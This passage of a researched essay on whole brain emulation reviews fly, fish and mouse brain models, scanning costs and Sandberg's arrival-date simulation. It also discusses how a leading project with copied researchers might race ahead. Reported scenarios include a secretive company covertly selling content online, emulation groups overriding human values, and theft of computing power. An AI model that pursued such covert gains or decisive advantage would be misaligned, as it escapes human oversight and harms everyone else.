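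The complete map seems to have mattered a lot, because earlier models without it predicted little about particular neurons. In 2019 and 2022, two groups simulated about 15% of the fly's neurons and inferred many of the connections from which cells lay close together. The improvement in 2024 looks like a threshold, but the earlier models had both missing cells and guessed connections, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more.

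Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, got good results from a partial map. The fly's visual system repeats the same circuit across the eye, so they reconstructed a small region and copied it into 721 columns containing about 45,000 neurons. The map did not show how strong the synapses were or how fast the cells responded, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. Neurons in the model then developed preferences known from real flies, including cells that respond to movement in only one direction. Performance depended heavily on having the right wiring and on correctly marking each synapse as excitatory or inhibitory. For partial success, a complete map of one circuit may therefore matter more than a map of the whole brain.

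### The "uploaded" fly

A March 2026 video from Eon Systems shows its simulated fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of its brain activity. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the emulated brain's own circuits drove these behaviours. Chief executive Michael Andregg posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", which *No we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes. Andregg also cited "91% behavior accuracy", but a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not tell what that meant. The figure matches Shiu's score on the 164 predictions, which tested a brain model with no body.

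Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is mainly Shiu's model, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the body tastes or touches into activity in sensory neurons and updates the brain. It then reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes the result to the controllers that move the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly the ones they used affect turning or speed.

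The walking controllers had already learned their movements by imitating real flies, so the brain model sets direction and speed but does not generate the individual steps. Lappalainen's visual model is also connected, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects the simulated fly's behavior.

A lifelike walk is poor evidence that a brain model is accurate. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network with no connectome. A better test would be to scramble the connections in Eon's brain model and see whether the fly still found its food. Eon's account reports no such test, and the company had not released its code for joining brain to body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* appeared.

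Eon showed that signals passing through a real connectome can guide a body towards food and make it stop to clean off imaginary dust. This is a partial success, smaller than the advertising claimed. The company itself warns against treating it as proof that structure alone is enough. Even sympathetic groups objected to the word "upload". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, for example, called for agreed criteria of success before anyone makes such announcements.

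In September 2026, after Janelia and Google released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons, programmers soon had it "playing" Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind such demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly model that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained so much extra software around the connectome that its wiring hardly mattered.

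The nerve cord is still an advance because it contains circuits that turn the brain's commands into movements. Minnick and colleagues' fly model already included a nerve cord.

### The zebrafish

Researchers can record most of a zebrafish larva's brain at work, which they cannot yet do in flies. The larva is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. For ZAPBench, a public benchmark released in 2025, researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns, flashes of light and other displays. They captured about one image a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

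Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a network on these images to forecast the next ones, again without any wiring data. It beat methods that track each neuron separately when given only a short stretch of past activity, and did about as well when given a longer one. In a task the network had never seen, its forecasts were better one step ahead than further into the future. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

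Researchers have since imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and they expected to finish its connectome in 2026. They could then measure how much knowing the wiring improves the forecasts for nearly a whole vertebrate brain, which nobody has been able to do before.

One study suggests that a map of the brain's wiring can help predict how its neurons behave. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of one fish's brainstem that controls its eyes. They then built a simple model in which the strength of a connection depends only on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 fish.

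### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of its brain mapped at this level of detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the whole, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS consortium published the map in 2025, together with recordings of about 75,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had checked only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

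The most successful mouse model was built from recordings of neural activity, without the wiring map. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it learned to predict how each neuron would respond to new films. Once its core had been trained on eight mice, the network could be fitted to a new mouse by retraining only its inputs and outputs, which worked better than training from scratch. Models of this kind improve steadily with more data. But they imitate the cortex's responses without copying its mechanism, so their steady progress is weak evidence about whether an emulation would progress the same way.

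Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, built a model closer to an emulation. They simulated about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and estimated the connections statistically from many experiments. After tuning, the model's cells resembled those of a real mouse in how fast they fired and which directions of movement they responded to most strongly. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the model did not match another measurement, the flow of current through the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing the strength of connections and adding feedback from other brain areas. Many different settings can produce the same firing rates, so a model can match those rates even if its settings are wrong.

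Nobody has yet connected a mouse brain model to a simulated body. Eon planned to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years of its fly video, according to The Decoder.

### What is missing, and what it would cost

The table shows how much of each brain researchers have mapped and recorded, and roughly what it costs to reconstruct a neuron. The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

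| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best share recorded at once | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, about ten animals | 50% | $16,500 (1980s) |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned, still being corrected | 80% | $100 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, one female and one male | 1% | $214 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2%, mostly uncorrected | 1–2% | $1,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly uncorrected | Near 0% | No estimate |

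At $1,000 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $70 billion. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that paying people to correct the tracing would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, or about $1.43 a neuron.

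Most of that fall depends on replacing human proofreaders. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER implies a proofreading rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, 84 times the rate of about 800 in the Wellcome estimate. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 84 still leaves $83 million to $250 million before any imaging, so Schons's $100 million requires further savings. These could come from swelling the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, and from giving each neuron a "barcode" of proteins so that software can recognise its fragments. Elsewhere in the same Asimov Press essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect that connectome to take 10 to 15 years.

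Recording is the harder problem, because it has to happen in a living brain. Microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, since deeper tissue scatters the light. Schons expects that, if present trends continue, whole-brain recordings are decades away for mice and centuries away, or impossible, for humans.

The proposed way around this is to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour from samples in which researchers have measured both, then apply that rule to brains they can only scan. Holler and colleagues provided some evidence for this approach in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But nobody knows how many samples researchers would need to learn such a rule. Schons thinks it could take anywhere from 100 to 10,000 "cubic-millimetre-hours", which is 10 to 1,000 samples if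 each is one cubic millimetre recorded for ten hours. He hopes each sample will cost $0.5 million to $5 million, so the total could be between $5 million and $5 billion.

No one knows which biological details an emulation can leave out. Nearly all current models omit hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Zanichelli and colleagues want to find out which details matter in small animals by collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individuals. Schons estimates that a good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons would cost about $100 million, the first mouse emulation $1 billion and the first human emulation tens of billions. He says the mouse figure could easily be ten times too low.

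### From a fly to a human

Models of the fly's feeding circuit, the fly's motion detectors and the fish's eye control are the clearest partial successes. Each does one thing well while the rest of the animal is missing or inactive, which counts against the idea that all of a brain's functions arrive at a single threshold. These cases were favourable because biologists already knew what the circuits did and could tell when a model had got them right. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge is to repeat this across a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. The successes also don't count against Hanson's narrower point, since no employer would pay for what these models can do.

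Simulations of the worm seem to fail because something is missing, but there are several candidates and researchers have not tried adding them one at a time. That test would support gradual progress if the simulated worm gained a new behaviour with each addition, or a threshold if it stayed useless until the last one. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would supply much of what the test needs. They expected the measurements to take thousands of hours of experiments.

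Flies may need less of this work. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring one neuron's influence on another only where the two share a synapse, which is about 0.01% of all pairs. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often untrue in the worm.

Success in modeling a fly brain might not carry over to a human brain, partly because the two depend on inborn wiring to different degrees. Brains are built to much the same plan from one fly to the next, and Mineault argues that this plan determines most of what they do, whereas more of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. Researchers can also test a fly model's predictions directly by breeding flies in which they can switch a single type of neuron on or off, which they cannot do in people.

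Larger brains are also harder to trace accurately because their fibres are longer. Suppose tracing software makes one mistake in every 100,000 slices, each 30 nanometres thick. A fibre half a millimetre long, plausible in a fly, crosses about 17,000 slices and has an 85% chance of being traced without an error. For a fibre one centimetre long, which crosses 333,000 slices, the chance is under 4%.

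The biggest difference between emulating a fly and emulating a human may be what counts as success. Schons expects that the first emulations will combine data from many animals, because no single animal will supply enough, and so won't copy any one individual. That hardly matters for flies, which all feed in much the same way. A human brain model built like this might reach level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success but not level 5, because it wouldn't have any particular person's memories.

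## Does it matter which technology is finished last?

A human emulation needs computing, scanning and modelling, so it can arrive only when all three are ready. Which one is finished last affects how much warning people get and how many copies the first successful project can run.

### If computing comes last

If laboratories could already scan a human brain and model its cells, and lacked only a large enough computer, they would already have emulated smaller brains, which need less computing. Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case, because animal emulations would show that the method works before anyone had enough computing power to emulate a person.

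A rough estimate of how long the warning might last assumes that the computing an emulation needs is proportional to its number of neurons, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so a given budget would buy a mouse emulation about ten halvings, or 20 years, before a human one. A fruit fly emulation would come about 38 years before a human one, and an emulation of a macaque, which has some 6 billion neurons, seven or eight years before.

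The first human emulation might also be slow. An emulation that runs at a thousandth of human speed needs only a thousandth of the computing power, so a laboratory could run one for $1 million when a full-speed copy cost $1 billion. It would take nearly three hours to give an answer that takes a person ten seconds. It would be too slow to employ, but it would prove that the method worked on people, about 20 years before the price of a full-speed copy fell to $1 million.

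### If scanning comes last

At the Jane Street debate, Hanson said this case worried him less because he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan once it was cheap enough. A group might be able to do this before any single laboratory could. For example, if a scan cost $10 billion and the price halved every two years, a laboratory with $1 billion would have to wait almost seven years, but ten such laboratories could pay for it together immediately. Outsiders could also follow the falling price and see that the scan was getting close.

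Computers would have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, so the consortium might be able to run many copies of very few people. Sandberg points out that a handful of scanned brains could become the templates for a large population. Those templates would also be easy to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects scanning a human brain to always be a large physical undertaking, but estimates that the resulting data would cover 170 trillion synapses at roughly 100 bits each. That is about two petabytes, which would fit on a hundred large hard drives. Anyone who obtained the drives and the software could run the same person.

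### If modelling comes last

Hanson thought that finishing the modelling last would be the most disruptive order, because nobody can tell when it will be finished. Laboratories might have complete scans and computers fast enough to run them, and still fail for decades because they had misunderstood how some type of cell behaves. Sandberg doubts that anyone can estimate the delay from similar projects. Researchers couldn't tell which projects were similar until they knew what kind of problem they faced, and by then the comparison would come too late to help.

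If computing is ready before modelling, a hardware overhang builds up, meaning that computing is so cheap when emulation first works that many copies can run at once. Suppose that in some year $1 billion first buys enough computing to run one human emulation at normal speed, and that the price halves every two years. If scanning and modelling are ready by then, the first emulation costs $1 billion, and the price takes ten halvings, or 20 years, to fall to about $1 million. If modelling is 20 years late, the first emulation costs about $1 million, and a project with $1 billion can immediately run about a thousand copies.

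Million-dollar emulations arrive in the same year in both histories. The delay removes the preceding 20 years of more expensive emulations, during which governments, employers and workers could have adjusted.

Sandberg measures this effect by the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the technology first works. In his model, that number is between 0.001 and 1 when computing comes last, because he assumes that projects spend between $1 million and $1 billion on the computer. It can be far higher when scanning or modelling comes last. The largest overhangs occur when the brain turns out to be simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes late.

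### Which order is likely?

In 2011 Hanson considered a large overhang relatively unlikely. His wording in the transcript is muddled, but Yudkowsky took him to mean that computing would still be expensive when the other technologies were ready, and Hanson agreed that in that case an emulation would not bring its makers huge economic power. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, gives a possible reason for a smaller overhang, which is that emulations might use hardware less efficiently than other forms of AI. In Sandberg's simulation, computing comes last in just over half of cases.

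The order has been different for small animals. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5, which tracks voltages and currents inside each cell, scales down by neuron count to about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations a second for a worm, less than one good graphics card provides. Researchers also have the worm's wiring, so modelling is what's still missing. By the same scaling, emulating a fly takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers reached that speed in 2012, twelve years before anyone published a complete connectome of an adult fly's brain.

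For humans, the order in which the technologies are finished depends heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. Level 4, which tracks the firing of individual neurons and changes in their synapses, requires about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed that speed in 2022. If level 4 is enough, computers are already fast enough and the overhang has begun to grow. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If the price of that computing power halved every two years from 2022, it would fall from $600 million to about $73,000 by 2048.

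If an emulation needs level 5, it requires 10,000 times as much computing. At the same rate of progress, a machine of Frontier's price would not reach that speed until around 2049, so an emulation that worked in 2048 would have no overhang. Both calculations assume that prices keep halving every two years and that processing speed is the main limit, although memory and communication between processors could matter more.

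Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, made a general argument about such delays. They began with several AI researchers' forecast that cheap hardware would match the brain within a few decades and the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In a summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), Sandberg questioned whether software would follow so readily. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suspected that discoveries had to come in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

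If software is easy, the first human-level AI should arrive as soon as a rich project can afford the hardware. Few copies can run at first, and their number grows only as fast as computing capacity does. If software is hard, AI arrives late, when hardware is abundant, and the change is abrupt. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue consistently for a transition that was both late and smooth. AI has since improved largely by using far more computing, so the evidence from 2010 is weaker now. The argument applies better to emulation, because faster computers can do little to speed up experiments on living brains. Sandberg wrote that an emulation project stuck on neuroscience would build up the same surplus of hardware.

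However, a late emulation could still arrive gradually if computing caused the delay. Shulman and Sandberg assume that hardware keeps improving, whereas Sandberg's 2014 simulation allows progress in computing to level off. In that simulation, emulation tends to arrive later when computing is the last technology to be ready. A late arrival is therefore a good reason to expect a sudden one only if scanning or modelling caused the delay.

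### What could the first project do with its lead?

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than $1 billion. If the prize were worth $10 trillion, that chance would be worth $100 billion. He expected the first success to attract much more money, and he thought rivals could soon copy the method because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. He found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

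He also expected sales to take time, because regulators might need months or years to approve emulations and businesses would have to reorganise around them. The first team to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or make it cheap. A leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not think it could take over.

Carl Shulman replied on the same day that the leader could put copies of its own engineers to work on the emulation software. Once a copy cost less to run than an engineer's salary, the supply of experts would no longer limit the research, and computing would limit it instead. He described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years spent on improving the emulation. The amount of hardware is *h*, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of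 hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

More knowledge raises efficiency, which allows more copies to run on the same machines, and they add knowledge faster.

The size of this effect depends on the overhang. In the table, 1,000 people have worked for ten years when the first emulation runs, and the project then spends $1 billion on hardware. The people keep working, each copy does as much research as one person, and efficiency rises in proportion to the total work done.

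| How late modelling is | Price of one emulation | Copies at the start | Time to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $1 billion | 1 | 10 years |
| 10 years | $31 million | 32 | 9.5 years |
| 20 years | $1 million | 1,000 | 4 years |
| 30 years | $31,000 | 33,000 | 11 weeks |
| 40 years | $950 | 1 million | 2 days |

A one-year lead would matter little in the first two rows and might be decisive in the last two, so Hanson's and Shulman's expectations could both be right, each for a different order of arrival. Shulman did not think the leader would be limited to a modest budget. A government could give the leader much of its country's computing power, or a secretive company could earn money by selling music, games and books online without revealing who had made them.

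The two-day figure in the last row is hard to believe because it assumes that a million copies would work as a million independent researchers who never wait for one another. Shulman and Sandberg saw that some discoveries in AI research have to wait for others, and that limit would apply here too. Running the copies faster would shorten their thinking time, but they would still need computer time to test each new version of the software. Efficiency might also get harder to improve. If it rose only with the square root of the work done, a million copies would need one week for the first doubling, two for the second and four for the third.

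Researchers now debate a similar feedback in AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems might improve their own software without waiting for better chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the objection that research needs computing power as well as researchers. One economic formula it considers caps progress at about 30 times the current pace, no matter how many AI researchers are added. Under that limit, work that would take 1,000 people ten years would still take at least four months.

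Hanson had a different objection. He argued that Shulman had overlooked what copies would cost the leader. Suppose a copy costs $100,000 a year to run and rents for $300,000. A leader that uses the copy for research gives up $300,000 in rent, the same amount a rival would pay to hire one. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers wholesale while everyone else paid retail. Hanson's point holds if the leader rents copies to its rivals. If it rents out none, it loses that income, but rivals cannot hire a copy at any price. Shulman expected the leader to keep its copies to itself, because selling the technology would risk losing sole control of it.

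Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether copies would cooperate. Shulman thought a project could choose a loyal expert and make millions of copies that started with the same aims. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideological movements split, and that a company seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) develops his idea, arguing that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could override human values, but might also help solve problems that require global cooperation.

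Hanson doubted that one project could win everything, but he still expected the world economy to change quickly. He extrapolated from the beginnings of farming and industry in a 2008 article, quoted at length by the economics website Econlib (2008). If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of a noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. He expected growth to speed up 60 to 250 times, and the economy to double every week to a month instead of every 15 years. Those figures do not quite agree, since a speed-up of that size would mean doubling every three weeks to three months. *The Age of Em* later gave a doubling time of a few weeks or months, and called such predictions fantastic because they rest on so few past cases.

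Emulation might also lead quickly to superhuman AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as "not a stable resting point". Shulman had asked Hanson in 2008 whether a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, could really fail to write a superhuman AI within a month.

### Which order is most dangerous?

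Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research advances. They thought emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In the overhang example, the safer order would be to finish the modelling before computing becomes cheap.

They were less sure of a second conclusion, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people would then have been scanned by the time emulation worked, so the first population of emulations would be larger. But Hanson found this order the most disruptive. The two views are easier to reconcile if the gap is short. A two-year wait for modelling would allow time for more scans while the price of computing only halved, whereas a 30-year wait would cut the price about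 33,000-fold. A varied first population might not last, because in *The Age of Em* Hanson expects competition to leave a world populated mostly by copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work.

Computer security could matter as much as the order of arrival. Eckersley and Sandberg judged that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but likely to destabilise international politics if processing time is easy to steal. Theft could create an overhang even if computing is the last technology to be ready. If the hardware for each copy cost $1 billion, an honest project might afford only one, but a thief who seized $1 trillion worth of other people's machines could run a thousand.

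The same uncertainty affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg thought openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it could be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they could not. They tentatively favoured open research and free software. Publication would probably shorten the leader's advantage, but it would also give emulation software to anyone who could steal the computing time to run it.

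## What does a simulation of the development process predict?

The median date of 2064 quoted earlier comes from a simulation that Sandberg published in 2014. He combined separate guesses about computing, money, scanning and modelling instead of guessing the date of emulation directly. His method, Monte Carlo simulation, repeats one calculation many thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges the forecaster considers plausible. The forecast probability of emulation by a given year is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

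### The inputs

Each run begins with a level of detail drawn from the roadmap's scale. Sandberg centred the draws on level 5 (voltages and currents within cells), in line with the views of the 2007 workshop, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how many operations per second the emulation needs.

The run then picks a random computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a third of the projects spend less than $10 million.

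The program next fits an S-shaped curve to the price of computing, using points picked at random from a historical record, with some used twice and others left out. The curve always rises steeply and eventually levels off, but when and at what height it does so differ from run to run. Computing is ready in the first year the budget covers enough of it.

Scanning and modelling start on the same date, somewhere in the 30 years after 2014. That is when laboratories stop exploring small samples and start trying to scan whole brains on an industrial scale. Sandberg treated scanning as an engineering project comparable to the Human Genome Project and assumed it would take 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10. About one draw in six from that distribution is negative, and the program drops the minus sign. The time needed for modelling has a standard deviation of 30 years because it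 depends on funding, luck and whether researchers choose methods that suit the brain.

The arrival date T is the latest of the three completion dates:

T = max(T computing, T scanning, T modelling)

This rule makes the expected date for emulation later than the expected date for each technology it needs. If each technology had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, all three would be ready by then in only 12.5% of runs. Each would need a 79% chance for emulation to have an even chance. The effect is weaker in the simulation because the shared start date tends to make scanning and modelling ready early or late together.

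### One run by hand

Suppose a run draws a budget of $100 million and level 5, which takes 10²² operations a second. The project can't afford that until a dollar buys 10¹⁴ operations a second. In this run, a dollar buys 10⁷ in 2014 and ten times as many every five years, until the curve levels off at 10²¹. Going from 10⁷ to 10¹⁴ takes seven tenfold increases, or 35 years, so computing is ready in 2049.

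In the simulation, serious research starts in 2028. Scanning takes 13 years and is ready in 2041. Modelling takes 34 years and finishes last, so emulation arrives in 2062. By then computers have had 13 extra years to improve, and a dollar buys about 400 times as much computing as in 2049. The project can run 400 emulations at once, and $1 million buys four.

If the same run had drawn level 6, the emulation would have needed a thousand times as much computing, which would have taken another 15 years. Computing would then have been the last technology to be ready, in 2064. The emulation would have arrived only two years later, but $1 million would have paid for a hundredth of an emulation instead of four emulations. If the price curve had levelled off at 10¹⁶ operations per dollar, the project would never have reached the 10¹⁷ it needed, and the run would have ended without an emulation.

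### Three versions of the answer

Sandberg simulated 100,000 cases and reported three versions, which differ only in how he treated the price of computing. He calculated the dates using only the cases in which emulation arrives.

| | Main version | Older price data | Plain exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of arrivals by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half of arrivals by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
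| Three quarters of arrivals by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Runs with no emulation, ever | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |
| Modelling last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |

The version with older price data is more pessimistic than the main one, even though its median arrival date is five years earlier. The median counts only the runs in which emulation arrives, and in this version that is just 49% of them. Emulation has therefore arrived in about 25% of all runs by 2059 and about 37% by 2074. In the main version, it has arrived in 40% of all runs by 2064 and 60% by 2080.

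The median is earlier because it leaves out the runs that fail. When the amount of computing a dollar buys levels off at a low value, runs that need a lot of computing never finish. The remaining runs are mostly those whose computing needs were easy to meet, so they finish early, and modelling is more often what delayed them.

Sandberg warned against reading the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. But the median is easy to misquote because it leaves those runs out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the probability of emulation by 2064 as about 50% without stating the condition that emulation is possible, and credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap.

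The choice of curve affects the arrival date more than the chance variation shown in the table. Half of the arrivals in the main version fall within 27 years of each other, but switching to a plain exponential moves the median by 51 years. The quartiles of a single version therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

### How many emulations $1 million buys

When computing is the last technology to arrive, $1 million buys at most one emulation. When scanning or modelling arrives last, results cluster most densely below 1,000 emulations per $1 million. But Sandberg reports that the top quarter of these results reach several billion, and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶, more than a million emulations for every person alive. If each used 20 watts, as a human brain does, 10¹⁶ emulations would use more power than the Earth receives from sunlight. Sandberg said it was unclear how plausible such cases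 were.

The top tenth of Sandberg's results can safely be ignored because they come from the most extreme price curves. In one run in twenty, a dollar in 2100 buys more than 3 × 10⁵² operations a second. Sandberg cites in a footnote a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, so a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. The cluster of results below 1,000 does not depend on such curves.

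### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson liked the approach but objected to the price floor, the level below which computing never gets cheaper. He was responding to an early version that used the older data, in which many price curves flattened by about 2040. If that were right, he wrote, growing a brain in a womb would remain cheaper for eons than computing one. Hanson could believe that prices would fall more slowly, but not that they would soon stop falling for good while artificial computers still cost far more than biological ones. He also noticed that the budget for an emulation project never grows in the simulation, as if economic growth had ended.

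The objection is strong, but it leaves out the fact that an emulation has to calculate what each part of a cell does, while a living cell does it without any calculation. If emulation needs fine enough detail, it could cost more than a brain even with very cheap computing.

Sandberg later added the exponential version, which has no floor. Every run now eventually reaches emulation, as Hanson wanted, but the median moves to 2115 because a single exponential fitted to a century of data follows the average pace and misses the faster progress after 2000. The new version removed the floor but also slowed the growth, and the slower growth had the larger effect on the median. A fair test of Hanson's point would remove only the floor and keep the recent pace.

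Sandberg considered joining several exponentials to do something like this. He decided against it because a forecaster can always place the last bend near the end of the data, where nothing constrains the slope that follows. He did conclude that with faster growth, computing would be ready sooner and the forecast would depend more on scanning and modelling, the two inputs with the least evidence.

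### Guesses and missing parts

Sandberg told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the simulation mostly combines his own guesses. Running it 100,000 times makes the arithmetic precise but doesn't improve the guesses. The simulation's advantage is that someone who disagrees with one input can change it and see how the predictions change.

The paper also seems to contain an error in its units. Sandberg writes that emulation is probably infeasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ *million* instructions a second, and calls this roughly the level of proteins. The roadmap puts that level at 10²⁶ operations a second, ten million times less. Without the word "million", the figures would differ only by a factor of ten. Perhaps only the label is wrong, but if the program itself compared operations with millions of operations, its dates for when enough computing power will be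 available are decades too late.

The list of technologies may also be too short. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, points out that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. A slowly developing technology that nobody listed may hold up everything else. Because emulation arrives when the last prerequisite does, adding another can only delay it. Suppose the three listed technologies have a 50% chance of being ready by 2064, and that emulation also needs ten minor ones, each with an independent 95% chance. The chance that all ten are ready by then is about 60%, so the chance of emulation falls to about 30%.

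One possible source of delay is a simulated body and environment, which Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) list as a fourth essential technology in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*. It seems unlikely to cause much delay, since Sandberg and Bostrom found in their roadmap that simulating a body takes far less computing than simulating a brain. The tiny probes that would collect data inside living brains are more worrying. Eth and colleagues consider them one of the two most uncertain factors in the forecast, along with whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. Sandberg has no separate entry for probes, so his 30-year spread for modelling has to cover any delay in developing them.

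Alstott also argues that forecasters can often identify a bottleneck even when their estimates for each technology are poor. If one technology seems to need 40 years and the rest need 15, the first will still come last even if each estimate is off by ten years. Researchers who know which technology is slowest can work on it first.

The simulation also omits feedback that would bring both scanning and modelling forward. Sandberg draws their durations separately, but he suggests that good scans would speed up neuroscience and that better neuroscience would speed up scanning.

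### Computing prices in 2026

Twelve years after the paper, its assumptions about computing can be compared with actual prices. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 chip is 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years.

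The table shows how much the chips for one emulation would have cost at the end of 2025, and when different budgets would cover that cost if the trend continued.

| Level of detail | Cost of chips, end of 2025 | Affordable for $1 million | For $1 billion | For $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (neurons firing) | $11 million | 2032 | Already | Already |
| 5 (currents within cells) | $114 billion | 2054 | 2037 | 2026 |
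| 6 (also metabolites) | $114 trillion | 2071 | 2054 | 2043 |

The level 4 figure is far below the $600 million that the Frontier supercomputer cost in 2022. Frontier's speed rating uses 64-bit numbers, and its price covers the whole machine, not just the chips.

These dates assume that an emulation could use every chip at its peak speed. At a tenth of that speed, they would be five or six years later. The trend is also uncertain. If a doubling takes 2.3 years, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, $1 million would buy a level 5 emulation in 2064 instead of 2054.

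Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. Sandberg left it out because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips are the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains. A level 4 human emulation would need 8,000 terabytes, by the roadmap's estimate. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 28,000 chips to have enough memory, although about 400 would be fast enough. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, the hardware would cost $1.1 billion, compared with $16 million if speed were the only limit.

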